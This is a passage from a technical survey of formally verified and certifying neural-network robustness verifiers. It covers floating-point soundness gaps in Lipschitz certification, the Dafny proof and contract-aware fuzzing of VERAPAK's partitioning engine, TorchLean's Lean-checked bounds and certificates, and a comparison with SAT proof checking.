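The Dafny theorem has the same gap as the Isabelle theorems. It is about a network that computes with real numbers, but the certifier receives scores computed in 32-bit floating point (float32).

The slack in the Lipschitz bound does not always cover floating-point rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this with counterexamples to the certifier, which Murray helped write. If the true constant is $L^*$, the slack is $(L - L^*)\,\epsilon$, which shrinks with the radius $\epsilon$, whereas the rounding error does not. Rounding can therefore decide the class when an input is close to a class boundary and the radius is small enough.

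Murray's search starts from a test image and finds a nearby point that the network puts in another class. It then closes in on the boundary between the two classes until it has a certified input $x$ and an input $x'$ within the certified radius of $x$ that the network classifies differently. Finally, it moves $x$ outwards to make the radius as large as possible. Murray found 30 such pairs for each of the three networks in each of float16, float32 and float64, and confirmed them all in exact arithmetic.

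The radii in these pairs are often so small that they would worry few users, but an attacker who sets the network's parameters can cause failures at larger radii. Murray added a constant of one to four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect from the scores. The two changes cancel in real arithmetic, but float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys most of the detail in those neurons' values. The Lipschitz bounds stay the same because they do not depend on biases. For some certified test images, Murray then found a differently classified image within the standard radius. Both images in each pair were valid images with 8-bit pixels.

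Strictly speaking, the Dafny theorem does not cover networks with biases. But the obvious extension to biases would leave the bounds and the test unchanged, so the extended certifier would issue the same false certificates. Complete verifiers are vulnerable to related attacks, some of which depend on the exact hardware and software that run the network.

### The corrected test

Murray keeps the real-number Lipschitz bound and makes the test stricter:

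$$\hat m - \epsilon L - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the margin the floating-point network computes at the given input. $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at every other input within $\epsilon$. In the small classifier at $x = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the old test leaves 0.1 to spare, so the output still passes if the two bounds add up to less than 0.1. Even at a radius near zero, the margin now has to exceed the sum of these bounds, which excludes inputs too close to a boundary.

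The error terms come from a calculation that runs forward through the layers. Let $D_k$ bound the distance between the real and the floating-point values after layer $k$, with $D_0 = 0$. Then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is slightly more than $\lVert W_k \rVert$ and carries the old error forward, and $\beta_k$ is the new error from layer $k$. The new error grows with the size of the layer's inputs and with the factor $(1+u)^n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of terms in each sum and $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding. Before each layer, a further check confirms that no number can overflow, since the error formulas hold only for finite results.

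For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the factor is about 0.00005 in float32 and 0.47 in float16. In float16, the error allowance in the first layer alone is therefore nearly half the signal, which leaves no margin to certify. The corrected test accepts no standard test image there, whereas the old test gives false certificates.

Before the network is in use, its developer can also run it in float64 and measure how much the float32 values differ from the float64 ones. This measurement replaces part of the worst-case estimate in $E_{\text{ctr}}$. The Measured-Radii mode uses further measurements of this kind.

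### What the correction costs

The corrected certifier rejected every counterexample Murray tested it on. The table gives its verified robust accuracy in float32. The two EMNIST networks classify handwritten letters and digits, one into 62 classes and the other into 47.

| Network | Real-number test | Corrected test | With Measured-Radii | Computing norms | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 5.5 s | 2–5 ms |
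| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 10.3 s | 4–9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 19.5 s | 6–14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 18.4 s | 4–8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 90.8 s | 8–16 ms |

The loss is under three percentage points except on CIFAR-10. In float64, the correction causes no loss on any of these networks. CIFAR-10 was the hardest case even before the correction. Attacks refuted robustness for 3,342 of the 10,000 images, so up to two thirds may be robust, but the real-number test certified only 46%.

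For comparison, Murray adapted GPUPoly, a part of the verifier ERAN that also accounts for rounding in the network. GPUPoly bounds each neuron separately, and its rounding allowances build up much faster. In float32, its verified robust accuracy fell from 49.43% to 17.49% on Fashion MNIST and from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10. This was despite two advantages: it covered a smaller set of perturbations, and Murray's adaptation undercounted its rounding. In this comparison, the simpler method was easier to correct for rounding as well as easier to prove correct.

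Computing the CIFAR-10 norms now takes 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours. Murray runs Gram iteration in float64, with a proof that the result is never too low once the rounding error is added back. The new version also uses the smaller of $WW^{\top}$ and $W^{\top}W$, which for the first CIFAR-10 layer has 512 rows instead of 3,072.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, using an existing library of floating-point error bounds and assuming ten standard facts about the operator norm. The proof covers execution that follows the usual floating-point standard. TensorFlow, the framework used for these networks, departs from that standard in float32 and float64 by replacing extremely small results with zero. The bounds need only minute changes in those formats, which Murray has worked out but not yet checked in Rocq.

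The corrected certifier is a Python program, and no proof connects its code to the Rocq theorems, so a bug like the mishandled tie could return. The Dafny certifier rules out such bugs but assumes that the network's arithmetic does not round. No one seems to have published a certifier that accounts for rounding and whose code is proved correct, though the corrected test is short enough that writing one in Dafny looks feasible.

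## VERAPAK: proving the search engine and testing the rest

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new program so that they could prove all of it. Most existing verifiers use languages and libraries that proof tools handle badly, and their developers are unlikely to start again. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) worked with an existing verifier, VERAPAK, written in Python at Utah State University. They modelled one component in Dafny, the engine that cuts an input box into smaller boxes, and proved properties of the model. Then they tested the Python code against those properties.

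### How VERAPAK searches

The design goes back to a master's thesis by Smith (2020), *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*. VERAPAK is a framework around tools that the user can swap. A verification tool tries to prove that a box contains no violating input, and a falsification tool attacks the network to find one. The main loop keeps a queue of undecided boxes:

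1. Take a box from the queue. If it contains a violating input that is already known, cut it, send the piece with that input to the verification tool, and put the other pieces back in the queue.
2. Otherwise, pass the whole box to the verification tool, which answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".
3. If the answer is "unknown", cut the box, attack each piece, and put the undecided pieces back.

The engine takes a divisor $d$, a number $M$ of dimensions to cut, and a rule for choosing which dimensions, usually widest first. Davis and colleagues give the example of a box 10 wide and 8 high with $d = 4$. The engine cuts the longer side first, which gives four strips 2.5 wide, and then cuts each strip into four boxes 2 high. The 16 boxes each have area 5, so their total area is 80, the same as the original.

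In general there are $d^M$ pieces, so $M$ must be small for images. Halving all 784 pixel ranges of an MNIST image at once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

### Does the proof show that no input is lost?

As in the small network's proof, the pieces have to cover the whole original box. Davis and colleagues' theorem asserts that they do, but their Dafny contract for the engine does not state this covering property directly. The contract guarantees four other things:

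- There are exactly $d^M$ pieces.
- Every piece lies inside the original box.
- For any two different pieces, there is a dimension in which one ends at or before the point where the other begins.
- The volumes of the pieces add up to the volume of the original box.

(The written proof uses a strict inequality in the third condition. That is false for neighbours such as $[0, 2.5]$ and $[2.5, 5]$, but the Dafny version is right.)

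Containment, disjoint interiors and equal volume together imply that no input is lost, provided the original box has positive width in every dimension. Suppose some input $p$ in the original box lies in none of the pieces. There are finitely many pieces and each includes its own boundary, so $p$ is some distance away from all of them. A small enough box around $p$, inside the original, then touches no piece and has some positive volume $v$. The pieces lie in the remaining space and their interiors don't overlap, so their total volume is at most $V - v$, where $V$ is the volume of the original box. This contradicts the guarantee of equal volume.

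The printed contract is slightly too weak for this argument because it compares only pieces whose corners differ. In the example's first round of cuts, a list that contained the first strip twice and left out the second would still have four pieces with a total area of 80, and it would satisfy every clause. The algorithm never produces such a list, and a condition inside the engine rules out duplicates within a single cut by comparing pieces by their position in the list. But Dafny uses only the contract to verify code that calls the engine, and the contract is not enough to prove that the main loop covers every input. Comparing positions in the contract as well would fix this.

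Boxes with zero width in some dimension are a more serious problem, and they are common in practice. One benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes queries that let a single pixel of an image vary and fix all the others. A box with a fixed dimension has volume 0, and so does any collection of pieces inside it, even if the pieces leave part of the box uncovered. The condition on disjoint interiors also holds automatically, because every piece begins and ends at the same point in the fixed dimension.

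The contract's validity condition allows zero width, but it also requires a property called *nonEmptyRegion*, which the paper does not define. If *nonEmptyRegion* requires positive width in every dimension, the theorem does not apply to single-pixel queries. If it does not, the theorem applies but does not rule out lost inputs. One could treat fixed inputs as constants and measure volume only in the other dimensions. It would be simpler to state the covering property in the contract, since that property makes sense at any width and is easy to prove for a single cut.

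### Why the search stops

A box on the boundary between two classes may get the answer "unknown" however small it is, and the loop could then go on cutting forever. Real intervals can always be halved again, so shrinking boxes do not prove that the search ends. Davis and colleagues use the limited precision of floating-point numbers instead. The smallest positive float32 number is $2^{-149}$. After $k$ cuts, a side of length $W_0$ has length $W_0/d^k$, so it reaches that limit after at most

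$$K = \lceil \log_d (W_0 / 2^{-149}) \rceil$$

cuts. With $N$ dimensions, the bound is $N \times K$. For the 10 by 8 box with $d = 4$, $K = 77$ and $N \times K = 154$.

Dafny's real numbers have no smallest positive value, so the model gives each box a budget, *splits_left*, which starts at $N \times K$. Every piece gets a smaller budget than the box it came from. Dafny must then show that some whole number decreases at each step of the loop. A plain sum of the budgets would not work, since replacing one box of budget 10 with 16 boxes of budget 9 increases it. One suitable measure is the number of boxes that the search might still process. For a box with budget $s$ this is

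$$c(s) = 1 + d^M c(s - 1), \qquad c(0) = 1,$$

and a cut reduces the total over the queue by exactly 1. The model replaces the answers of the verification and falsification tools with arbitrary choices, so the proof also covers the worst case, in which every answer is "unknown".

The theorem guarantees only that the number of steps is finite. Cutting the example box down to the limit would produce $16^{77}$ boxes, or about $5 \times 10^{92}$, so in practice the search depends on its timeout.

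Without the timeout, the Python loop might never stop. Finite precision limits the number of different boxes, but the loop can process the same box repeatedly. Suppose it halves $[a, b]$ as the published algorithm does, where $a < b$ are neighbouring float32 numbers. The midpoint is not a float32 number, so the computer rounds it to $a$ or $b$, depending on the last binary digit of $a$. If it rounds to $b$, the first piece is $[a, b]$ again, and the loop can repeat indefinitely. If it rounds to $a$, both pieces are $[a, a]$ and $b$ is lost, unless a neighbouring box also contains it.

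The running code therefore needs either the same budget or a check for boxes that are too small to cut. Davis and colleagues describe the budget as representing the hardware's limits, which suggests that the Python code may not count splits. Smith's original version had an explicit stopping rule: it treated the inputs as points on a grid, such as the 256 possible values of an 8-bit pixel, and discarded any box without a grid point. This rule discards no possible input if the real inputs always lie on the grid.

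### What the proof takes for granted

The contract for the verification tool allows it to answer "safe" only if every input in the box satisfies the property. To answer "unsafe", it must either supply a valid violating input or have established that every input in the box violates the property. The falsification tool only has to propose inputs inside the box. VERAPAK runs each one through the network, so a bad proposal cannot produce a false counterexample. Both tools must return in finite time.

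To find the widest dimensions, the engine calls *argsort*, a function in the Python library NumPy that lists the positions of an array's entries in sorted order. Dafny can't verify NumPy's C code, so Davis and colleagues state as an axiom that *argsort* returns each position once, in the right order. Coverage depends only on each position appearing once. A wrong order would only slow the search, but a repeated dimension would produce the wrong pieces, because the algorithm always calculates the width of a slice from the original box. If it cut the strip $[7.5, 10]$ along the same side again, it would use slices 2.5 wide and produce $[10, 12.5]$, which lies outside the box.

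The corners are real numbers in the model but floats in the Python code. Dafny can reason about floats, but its solver, Z3, then has to work with individual bits, which quickly leads to timeouts.

At VNN-COMP 2022, an earlier version of VERAPAK answered UNSAT on 116 queries, and five of these answers were wrong. It used grid search for verification, with a spacing of 1/256 on image classifiers, and its developers acknowledged that it was not sound for floating-point arithmetic. A grid search can miss a violating input between grid points. VERAPAK also can't have tested every grid point, since each MNIST query allowed at least $7^{784}$ of them and the correct UNSAT answers took under 0.3 seconds each, not counting start-up. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* does not identify the component that caused the errors. If it was the verification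 step, a proof about how VERAPAK cuts boxes would not have prevented them.

### Testing the Python code against the contract

Fuzzing usually means feeding a program many altered inputs to try to make it crash. Davis and colleagues use it to look for cases where the Python code breaks the Dafny contract, and call this contract-aware fuzzing. Their generator slides, stretches or shrinks some sides of a box while keeping it within the contract's preconditions. The Python code then cuts the box, and a test program translated from the contract checks that there are the right number of pieces and that they are valid, stay inside the box, do not overlap and have the right total volume. Another test checks the axiom about *argsort*.

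They ran 100,000 inputs for each function and found no violations. If the inputs were independent random samples, this would put the failure rate below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. But fuzzing inputs are not independent, and a fault may occur only in boxes that the generator rarely produces.

Davis and colleagues do provide evidence that the boxes varied. In 10,000 random pairs, the boxes overlapped by less than 20% on average in each dimension. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds how many independent directions account for the variation in a dataset. For MNIST-sized boxes, which have 1,568 boundary values, 90% of the variation required 1,283 directions. The boxes were therefore not near copies of one another. But random noise would require even more directions, so a high count doesn't show that the boxes included awkward cases such as neighbouring floats.

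The tests also need tolerances, because exact comparisons would count harmless rounding as errors. The relative tolerance is $10^{-4}$. The paper gives the absolute tolerance as $10^{-5}$ in the main text and $10^{-7}$ in an appendix. With these tolerances, the tests can miss small gaps between pieces. For example, if the algorithm cuts $[0, 1]$ into ten pieces in 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless for a network with 64-bit inputs, because no 64-bit number lies inside it, but the theorem about real inputs is false for these pieces.

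The volume test may be nearly useless for images. A box with 784 sides of length 0.9 has a volume of about $10^{-36}$, far below either absolute tolerance. If the test multiplies the side lengths, as the contract does, it would accept any total close to zero, including zero. A bug that made every piece half the correct width could go unnoticed, since such pieces satisfy the other four conditions. Checking widths one dimension at a time would avoid this, and the Dafny proof already does so for single cuts.

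### Keeping the proof working

The model has about 100 lines of program logic and about 300 lines of proof. Dafny checks all of it in 2 minutes and 8 seconds on a desktop computer. The proof took considerable work, even though the algorithm only cuts intervals into equal parts.

The algorithm has three nested loops, and Z3 timed out when reasoning about them all together, so Davis and colleagues moved the innermost loop into a separate method with its own contract. Multiplication and division of real variables also made proofs unstable, meaning that a proof could succeed, then fail after a change to an unrelated part of the file. The researchers hid this arithmetic inside a function that Z3 may expand only in certain lemmas, and separately proved facts as basic as $ab \le ac$ for $a \ge 0$ and $b \le c$.

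"For all" statements caused another problem. Z3 applies such a statement only when a matching expression appears, and if Dafny can't identify a suitable pattern, Z3 may skip the statement without warning. The developers had to repeat parts of the *argsort* axiom after each call. They also had to help Z3 prove that each new piece lies inside some earlier box, because searching for that box took too long. The model now records which box each piece came from in a variable used only in the proof.

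These failures are safe because Dafny rejects an unstable proof and does not accept a false theorem. But they make changes laborious, and a change to the Python code does not even cause the proof to fail, because Dafny does not check that code. Someone has to update the model by hand and run the fuzzer again. Replacing the verification tool, however, requires no change to the proof as long as the new tool meets the same contract.

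### A proof in advance or a check after each run

Davis and colleagues contrast their work with the Imandra checker for Marabou. They call certificate checking "execution-dependent" because it validates one query after the solver has finished, whereas their proof covers every possible execution before the program runs. With this proof, users don't have to store and check a certificate for each answer. However, an accepted certificate shows that a particular query is UNSAT. The VERAPAK proof only covers how the search divides the input box, so it doesn't show that every piece is safe, which UNSAT also requires.

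That second part still depends on the unproved verification tool. On the small network, a tool with the faulty rule for negative weights would wrongly report that the whole box is safe for the query $y \le 0.5$ before the engine made any cuts, even though the partitioning proof would still hold.

None of the three theorems guarantees that no violating input exists when VERAPAK reports the original box safe. The current model cannot express this guarantee because it replaces the tools' answers with arbitrary choices. Adding such a theorem looks feasible. The proof would have to show that every input always lies in a box that is safe, unsafe or still undecided, and that a box with no budget left counts as undecided.

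The advance proof would guarantee much more if the verification tool's "safe" answers were proved or came with checked certificates. The Python engine would then be the remaining weak point. Dafny can compile to Python, so VERAPAK could run the verified code instead, once someone supplied a sorting function and a safe way to round the corner coordinates. Alternatively, VERAPAK could record its cuts for a small checker to repeat in exact arithmetic.

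## TorchLean: proved bounds and checked certificates in one system

VERAPAK's proof covers how the search divides a box, but not how a tool establishes that a piece is safe. TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, can establish this either by computing bounds with rules that have machine-checked proofs or by checking bounds that another program found. Robert Joseph George and colleagues released it in February 2026 and have since reworked much of it. One colleague, Huan Zhang, was first author of the 2018 paper that introduced CROWN, the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN.

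### One graph for running, bounding and proving

Most verifiers read the network from an exported file, usually in the ONNX format, and apply their own definition of each operation. *TORCHLEAN* calls the possible mismatch with the training program a "semantic gap". If the two programs order an image's dimensions differently, for example, the verifier may prove a property of the wrong function.

TorchLean instead defines the network once, as a graph in Lean. Each node records an operation, the earlier nodes that supply its inputs, and the shape of its output. The weights are in a separate store, indexed by node. The evaluator and the theorems about bounds and gradients all use the same Lean definitions of what each operation computes, so a bound on node 3 applies to the value the evaluator computes there.

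The small network from earlier sections has four nodes. The last two columns show the bounds that TorchLean's two methods would give on the input box $[-1, 1]$.

| Node | Operation | Value | Interval | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | $x$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $x$ |
| 1 | linear | $z_1,\ z_2$ | $[-1, 1],\ [-1, 1]$ | $x,\ -x$ |
| 2 | ReLU | $h_1,\ h_2$ | $[0, 1],\ [0, 1]$ | $\frac{x+1}{2},\ \frac{1-x}{2}$ |
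| 3 | linear | $y$ | $[0, 2]$ | $1$ |

Users write models in Lean in a style similar to PyTorch's, and TorchLean translates each model into a graph. A theorem guarantees that the graph computes the same results as the model, but only for a restricted class of forward computations.

Networks written outside TorchLean still have to be imported. For competition benchmarks, a Python script converts the ONNX file and the property into a form that Lean can read, and no proof covers that script. Newer versions can also capture a graph from a PyTorch or JAX program and check its structure and types. TorchLean's November 2026 README, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, notes that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. The single definition therefore closes the gap only for networks written in TorchLean. For imported networks, the gap moves to the import step, which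 is also where it lies in the Isabelle theories.

### Interval bounds with a soundness theorem

The interval method is IBP, and its soundness proof uses the same induction as the Isabelle argument, but over nodes instead of layers. The theorem states that if the input lies in its box, every node's value lies in the box that IBP computed for it, provided that both the evaluation and IBP return a result at that node. They return nothing if a weight is missing or a shape is wrong. The theorem is about the function that TorchLean runs, and the Isabelle theories still lack a result of this kind.

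*6.1. Verification*, a chapter of TorchLean's guide, lists the operations that the theorem covered in May 2026: addition, subtraction, entrywise multiplication, linear layers, matrix multiplication, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. TorchLean can run IBP on other operations, but those bounds are not proved. The theorem did not cover convolution or pooling, so a pooling bug like the one SoundnessBench exposed in auto_LiRPA could still occur. A user could avoid the problem by rewriting such a layer as one large matrix. According to the guide, some rules for functions such as tanh are heuristics, which the code marks as unsound, so the user has to check which rule a run applies to these functions.

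### Linear bounds

CROWN keeps more information than IBP. For every node, it stores two linear functions of the input, a lower bound and an upper bound on the node's value. On the small network, its upper bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the triangle bounds, which give $y \le 1$ without a split, as shown earlier.

The lower bound on an undecided ReLU can be any line $\alpha z$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$. The choice affects only how tight the result is. On the small network,

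$$y \;\ge\; \alpha_1 x - \alpha_2 x,$$

so equal slopes give $y \ge 0$, whereas $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ give only $y \ge -1$. TorchLean leaves the search for good slopes to outside tools.

TorchLean's general soundness theorem shows that linear bounds hold at every node if every operation's rule is sound. Separate proofs establish the soundness of individual rules, including the ReLU rule for any slope between 0 and 1. For functions such as tanh, the theorem explicitly assumes that the rule is sound, according to TorchLean's source documentation. For operations without a linear rule, TorchLean can use the IBP interval as a pair of constant bounds, which is safe but loose.

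### What a CROWN certificate contains

An external program such as α,β-CROWN can send its results to TorchLean as a file. A CROWN certificate identifies the input node and then gives:

- an interval for every node
- the claimed lower and upper linear bounds for every node
- optionally, the slope $\alpha$ for each undecided ReLU
- optionally, a phase for each ReLU: $1$ for active, $-1$ for inactive and $0$ for undecided.

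The checker goes through the graph in order. At each node it takes the linear bounds it has already checked for earlier nodes, looks up the weights, and applies its own rule with the slopes from the file. It accepts the node if the result matches the certificate's bounds within a small tolerance. If the certificate for the small network gave the bound $h_1 \le x/2 + 0.2$, the checker would compute $x/2 + 0.5$ and reject it. It also checks each neuron's phase against its interval. It would reject a certificate that marked the second neuron inactive, because $z_2$ can be as large as 1.

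The checker recomputes every linear bound, so the slopes are the useful part of the file and the claimed bounds add nothing to the proof. The checker is therefore close to a formally verified verifier that takes slopes as an extra input. It saves time only because it runs one pass with the final slopes, while the optimiser may have run hundreds. A Marabou checker, by contrast, never repeats the solver's calculation.

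The tolerance is there because the file stores numbers as decimals. It could let through a claimed bound that is slightly too tight, so the final step should use the recomputed bounds rather than those in the file. Wrong intervals are a more serious problem. If a certificate gave $z_1$ the interval $[-1, 0]$ instead of $[-1, 1]$, the phase "inactive" would pass and $h_1$ would become 0. TorchLean can recompute intervals with its IBP rules, but the guide's steps for checking a CROWN certificate read them from the file, so the result is reliable only if the IBP check also runs.

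Because the checker recomputes the intervals, the certificate format can express only some splits. If a solver splits on the second neuron and considers the case $z_2 \le 0$ without narrowing the input box, IBP still gives $z_2$ the interval $[-1, 1]$, so the checker would reject the phase. If the solver instead splits the input at $x = 0$, IBP gives $z_2$ the interval $[-1, 0]$ on the right half, and the checker would accept the phase. α,β-CROWN handles neuron splits with optimised multipliers, which this certificate does not include.

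### A weaker certificate for split searches

TorchLean's *6.12. Verification Certificates* documents a second kind of file, which α,β-CROWN can export when it splits the input box. For each leaf of the search, the file gives the leaf's box, the lower bounds the solver computed there, and the thresholds for those bounds. Lean checks that the dimensions agree, that each leaf lies inside the root box, and that every leaf marked as verified has at least one lower bound that exceeds its threshold.

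None of these checks involves the network, so a faulty solver could write any sufficiently large number as a lower bound and the file would pass. The checks also do not establish that the leaves cover the input box. The exporter calculates the root box from the leaves by taking the smallest and largest values in each dimension. For the small network, the leaves $[-1, -0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ would give the root $[-1, 1]$, and the certificate would pass although no leaf covered the interval $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

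The guide states the first limitation, describing the solver as trusted for the bounds. TorchLean's developers have described a stronger format, in which every leaf has its own CROWN certificate and Lean checks coverage, but the documented file lacks the data for this. By the definitions used so far, the documented file hardly counts as a certificate, because a separate program can't use it to confirm the answer.

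The table shows how far the soundness of each component was established in mid-2026.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Translation from a Lean model to a graph | proved for a restricted class of models |
| IBP | proved for the listed operations, otherwise only executed |
| Linear bounds at each node | proved for a core set including ReLU, assumed for functions such as tanh |
| CROWN certificates | linear bounds recomputed by Lean, with the same theorem behind them |
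| Leaf certificates | structure checked, bounds and coverage assumed |
| Import from ONNX or PyTorch | assumed |

### Three kinds of float32

Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but their arithmetic runs in compiled code outside the logic, and Lean's kernel cannot calculate with them. A theorem about real numbers therefore does not automatically apply to a program that uses these floating-point numbers. TorchLean provides two other versions of float32 to connect such theorems to programs.

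The first, called IEEE32Exec, defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, including infinities, signed zeros and the special value for invalid results. Programs can run on it, and theorems can refer to what they compute. The second, FP32, is simpler to reason about. It takes the exact real result of each operation and rounds it to the nearest float32 number. A theorem connects the two. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root,

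$$\mathrm{real}(a \circ_{32} b) = \mathrm{round}_{32}\big(\mathrm{real}(a) \circ \mathrm{real}(b)\big),$$

provided that no result overflows or is invalid. (Square root has one argument, but the statement is analogous.)

TorchLean can then bound the rounding error of each operation and carry the errors forward through the graph, much as Murray's certifier does layer by layer. The total is a proved value for $\delta$, the safety margin that the Isabelle theories can only estimate from test data. On the small network $\delta$ is 0, because negation, the ReLU and adding zero are exact.

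The verifier's bounds must also allow for rounding. TorchLean's interval operations over IEEE32Exec round outward, as described for Isabelle, and TorchLean proves that the resulting intervals contain the real-number result.

The standard for floating-point arithmetic does not fix the results of functions such as $e^x$, so the results can differ between systems. TorchLean includes its own versions of the common functions. It can also request guaranteed intervals from Arb and FLINT, two external numerical libraries, which the user then has to trust.

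### When native or GPU code runs instead

IEEE32Exec is slow, so longer runs use the processor's own arithmetic or a graphics processor. A theorem can still apply to such a run if it includes the premise that the hardware agrees with IEEE32Exec. TorchLean states this premise explicitly in Lean, but its developers have not proved it for any real machine. If the premise is false for a system, the theorem guarantees nothing about that system. This can happen because some systems replace extremely small results with zero, as Murray found for TensorFlow, whereas IEEE32Exec keeps them. Others fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding, or add numbers in a different order.

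A theorem may cover little, as with TorchLean's theorem that FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention layers in language models, equals ordinary attention. In the developers' sketch of the code, the mathematical version of FlashAttention is defined as ordinary attention, so the proof is a single word. The theorem is useful when a program replaces one operation with the other in a graph, but it does not show that the GPU code is correct, and the developers do not suggest that it does.

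The November version has stronger results of this kind, including a bound on the rounding error of the softmax calculation that FlashAttention uses, for every standard floating-point format. GPU runs now use LibTorch, the library underneath PyTorch, but the proofs do not cover LibTorch.

### Results on small networks

The main test uses 30 queries, in the format of the annual competition, about networks that classify handwritten digits. For each query, the program returns "safe" or "unknown". TorchLean has no branch and bound of its own yet, so it tries each query once, without splitting it into subproblems.

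| Program | Method | Safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | IBP | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| TorchLean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| TorchLean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External, A100 GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

IBP has the most complete proof, but it settled none of the queries. The six successes came from a version of CROWN that starts at the property and works backwards through the network. The theorems named in the guide are about bounds computed forwards, node by node, so it is unclear whether this backward pass has a full proof.

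The imported slopes made TorchLean faster but did not settle any more queries. The external program settled seven more, probably because it also tightens the bounds on the hidden neurons. Those bounds would have to be part of the certificate, and Lean would need more than IBP to check them. Lean did not check any of the 13 external answers in this test.

The times suggest that Lean is not prohibitively slow at this task. With imported slopes, TorchLean took 1.7 times as long as the external program on an ordinary processor. The comparison is rough, since the external program also searched for slopes and obtained tighter bounds. TorchLean used native 64-bit numbers in this test. Its developers call the results "Lean-verified", but Lean's kernel can't calculate with such numbers, and no proof accounts for their rounding here.

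Computation with exact 32-bit semantics is far slower. In another experiment, the developers trained a neural controller along with a function that should decrease as the controlled system moves, which would prove the system stable. With the same starting weights and ten candidate states, the search for states where this fails took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.1869 for the training loss over a small box. A positive loss presumably marks a violated condition, so this bound does not prove the controller stable there.

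The remaining certified example is a much easier one, a linear classifier for 8 by 8 images of digits, with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden neurons. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The check compares separate bounds on the scores, which can be too loose even for a linear network, so some of the uncertified images may be robust too.

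### From an accepted certificate to a theorem

TorchLean's checker runs as an ordinary compiled program, so its acceptance of a CROWN certificate is not by itself a Lean proof. According to the TorchLean README, a proof also requires the checker's soundness theorem, the theorem's hypotheses, and kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. LeanCert, a separate Lean library for numerical certificates, makes these steps explicit by first proving that a checker returned "true" and then applying the soundness theorem to that fact.

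As with Isabelle's generated code, the user can avoid slow evaluation in the kernel by trusting the compiler and runtime. With native floating-point numbers, the user must trust both, and must also trust that rounding did not change the outcome.

The division of labour seems sound. Training, the search for slopes and the choice of splits can stay outside Lean, where developers can change them freely. An error there can leave a query unanswered, but it cannot produce a false UNSAT as long as Lean recomputes the bounds. At present, however, Lean recomputes bounds only for single boxes, and the files that describe a whole search do not contain enough information to repeat it.

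Checking a full search this way would take one pass per leaf. If 14.21 seconds is the total for all 30 queries, one pass takes about half a second, and a search with 10,000 leaves would take roughly 80 minutes on native numbers. That is slow but feasible for an important property. With IEEE32Exec, it would probably be impractical.

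## Evidence from SAT solving and probabilistic model checking

No published experiment seems to have run a formally verified verifier and a certifying verifier on the same neural network queries. SAT solving and probabilistic model checking offer a closer comparison, because researchers in these older fields have taken both approaches to the same problem. SAT solving determines whether a Boolean formula can be made true. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to reach a given state.

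### What a SAT certificate contains

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each joining variables and negated variables with "or", and looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. As in neural network verification, a SAT answer comes with such an assignment, while an UNSAT answer needs a certificate, which is called a proof in SAT solving.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses some values and works out their consequences. When these contradict a clause, it learns a new clause that rules out the mistake. The certificate lists the learned clauses and ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Take four clauses about $a$ and $b$:

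$$(1)\ a \lor b \qquad (2)\ a \lor \neg b \qquad (3)\ \neg a \lor b \qquad (4)\ \neg a \lor \neg b$$

The solver learns clause 5, which contains only $a$. To confirm it, the checker assumes that $a$ is false. Clause 1 then forces $b$ to be true, which contradicts clause 2. For the empty clause, clause 5 makes $a$ true, clause 3 makes $b$ true, and clause 4 is contradicted. With $a$ as variable 1 and $b$ as variable 2, the whole certificate is two lines in the LRAT format:

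```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

In an LRAT proof, each line that adds a clause gives the clause's number, its contents, a zero, the older clauses to use in order, and another zero. The DRAT format leaves out the list of older clauses, which makes it easy for solvers to write, but a separate program, usually DRAT-trim, then has to work out the missing lists. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* reports that this typically takes as long as solving. DRAT-trim doesn't need to be proved correct, because the verified checker examines everything DRAT-trim adds.

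### IsaSAT, a solver proved correct

An Isabelle proof shows that Mathias Fleury's solver IsaSAT terminates and that its SAT and UNSAT answers are correct, though it may stop without an answer if an array outgrows the machine's limits. The developers start from abstract rules for CDCL and refine them step by step into more concrete programs, proving that each program returns only results the previous one allowed. The last program is in LLVM's intermediate language, which C and Rust compilers also use.

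Most of the work lies far from the abstract rules. *SAT solvers*, a talk about the project, gives the size of each layer:

| Layer | Lines of Isabelle |
|---|---|
| CDCL rules, extended to allow simplification | 4,000 |
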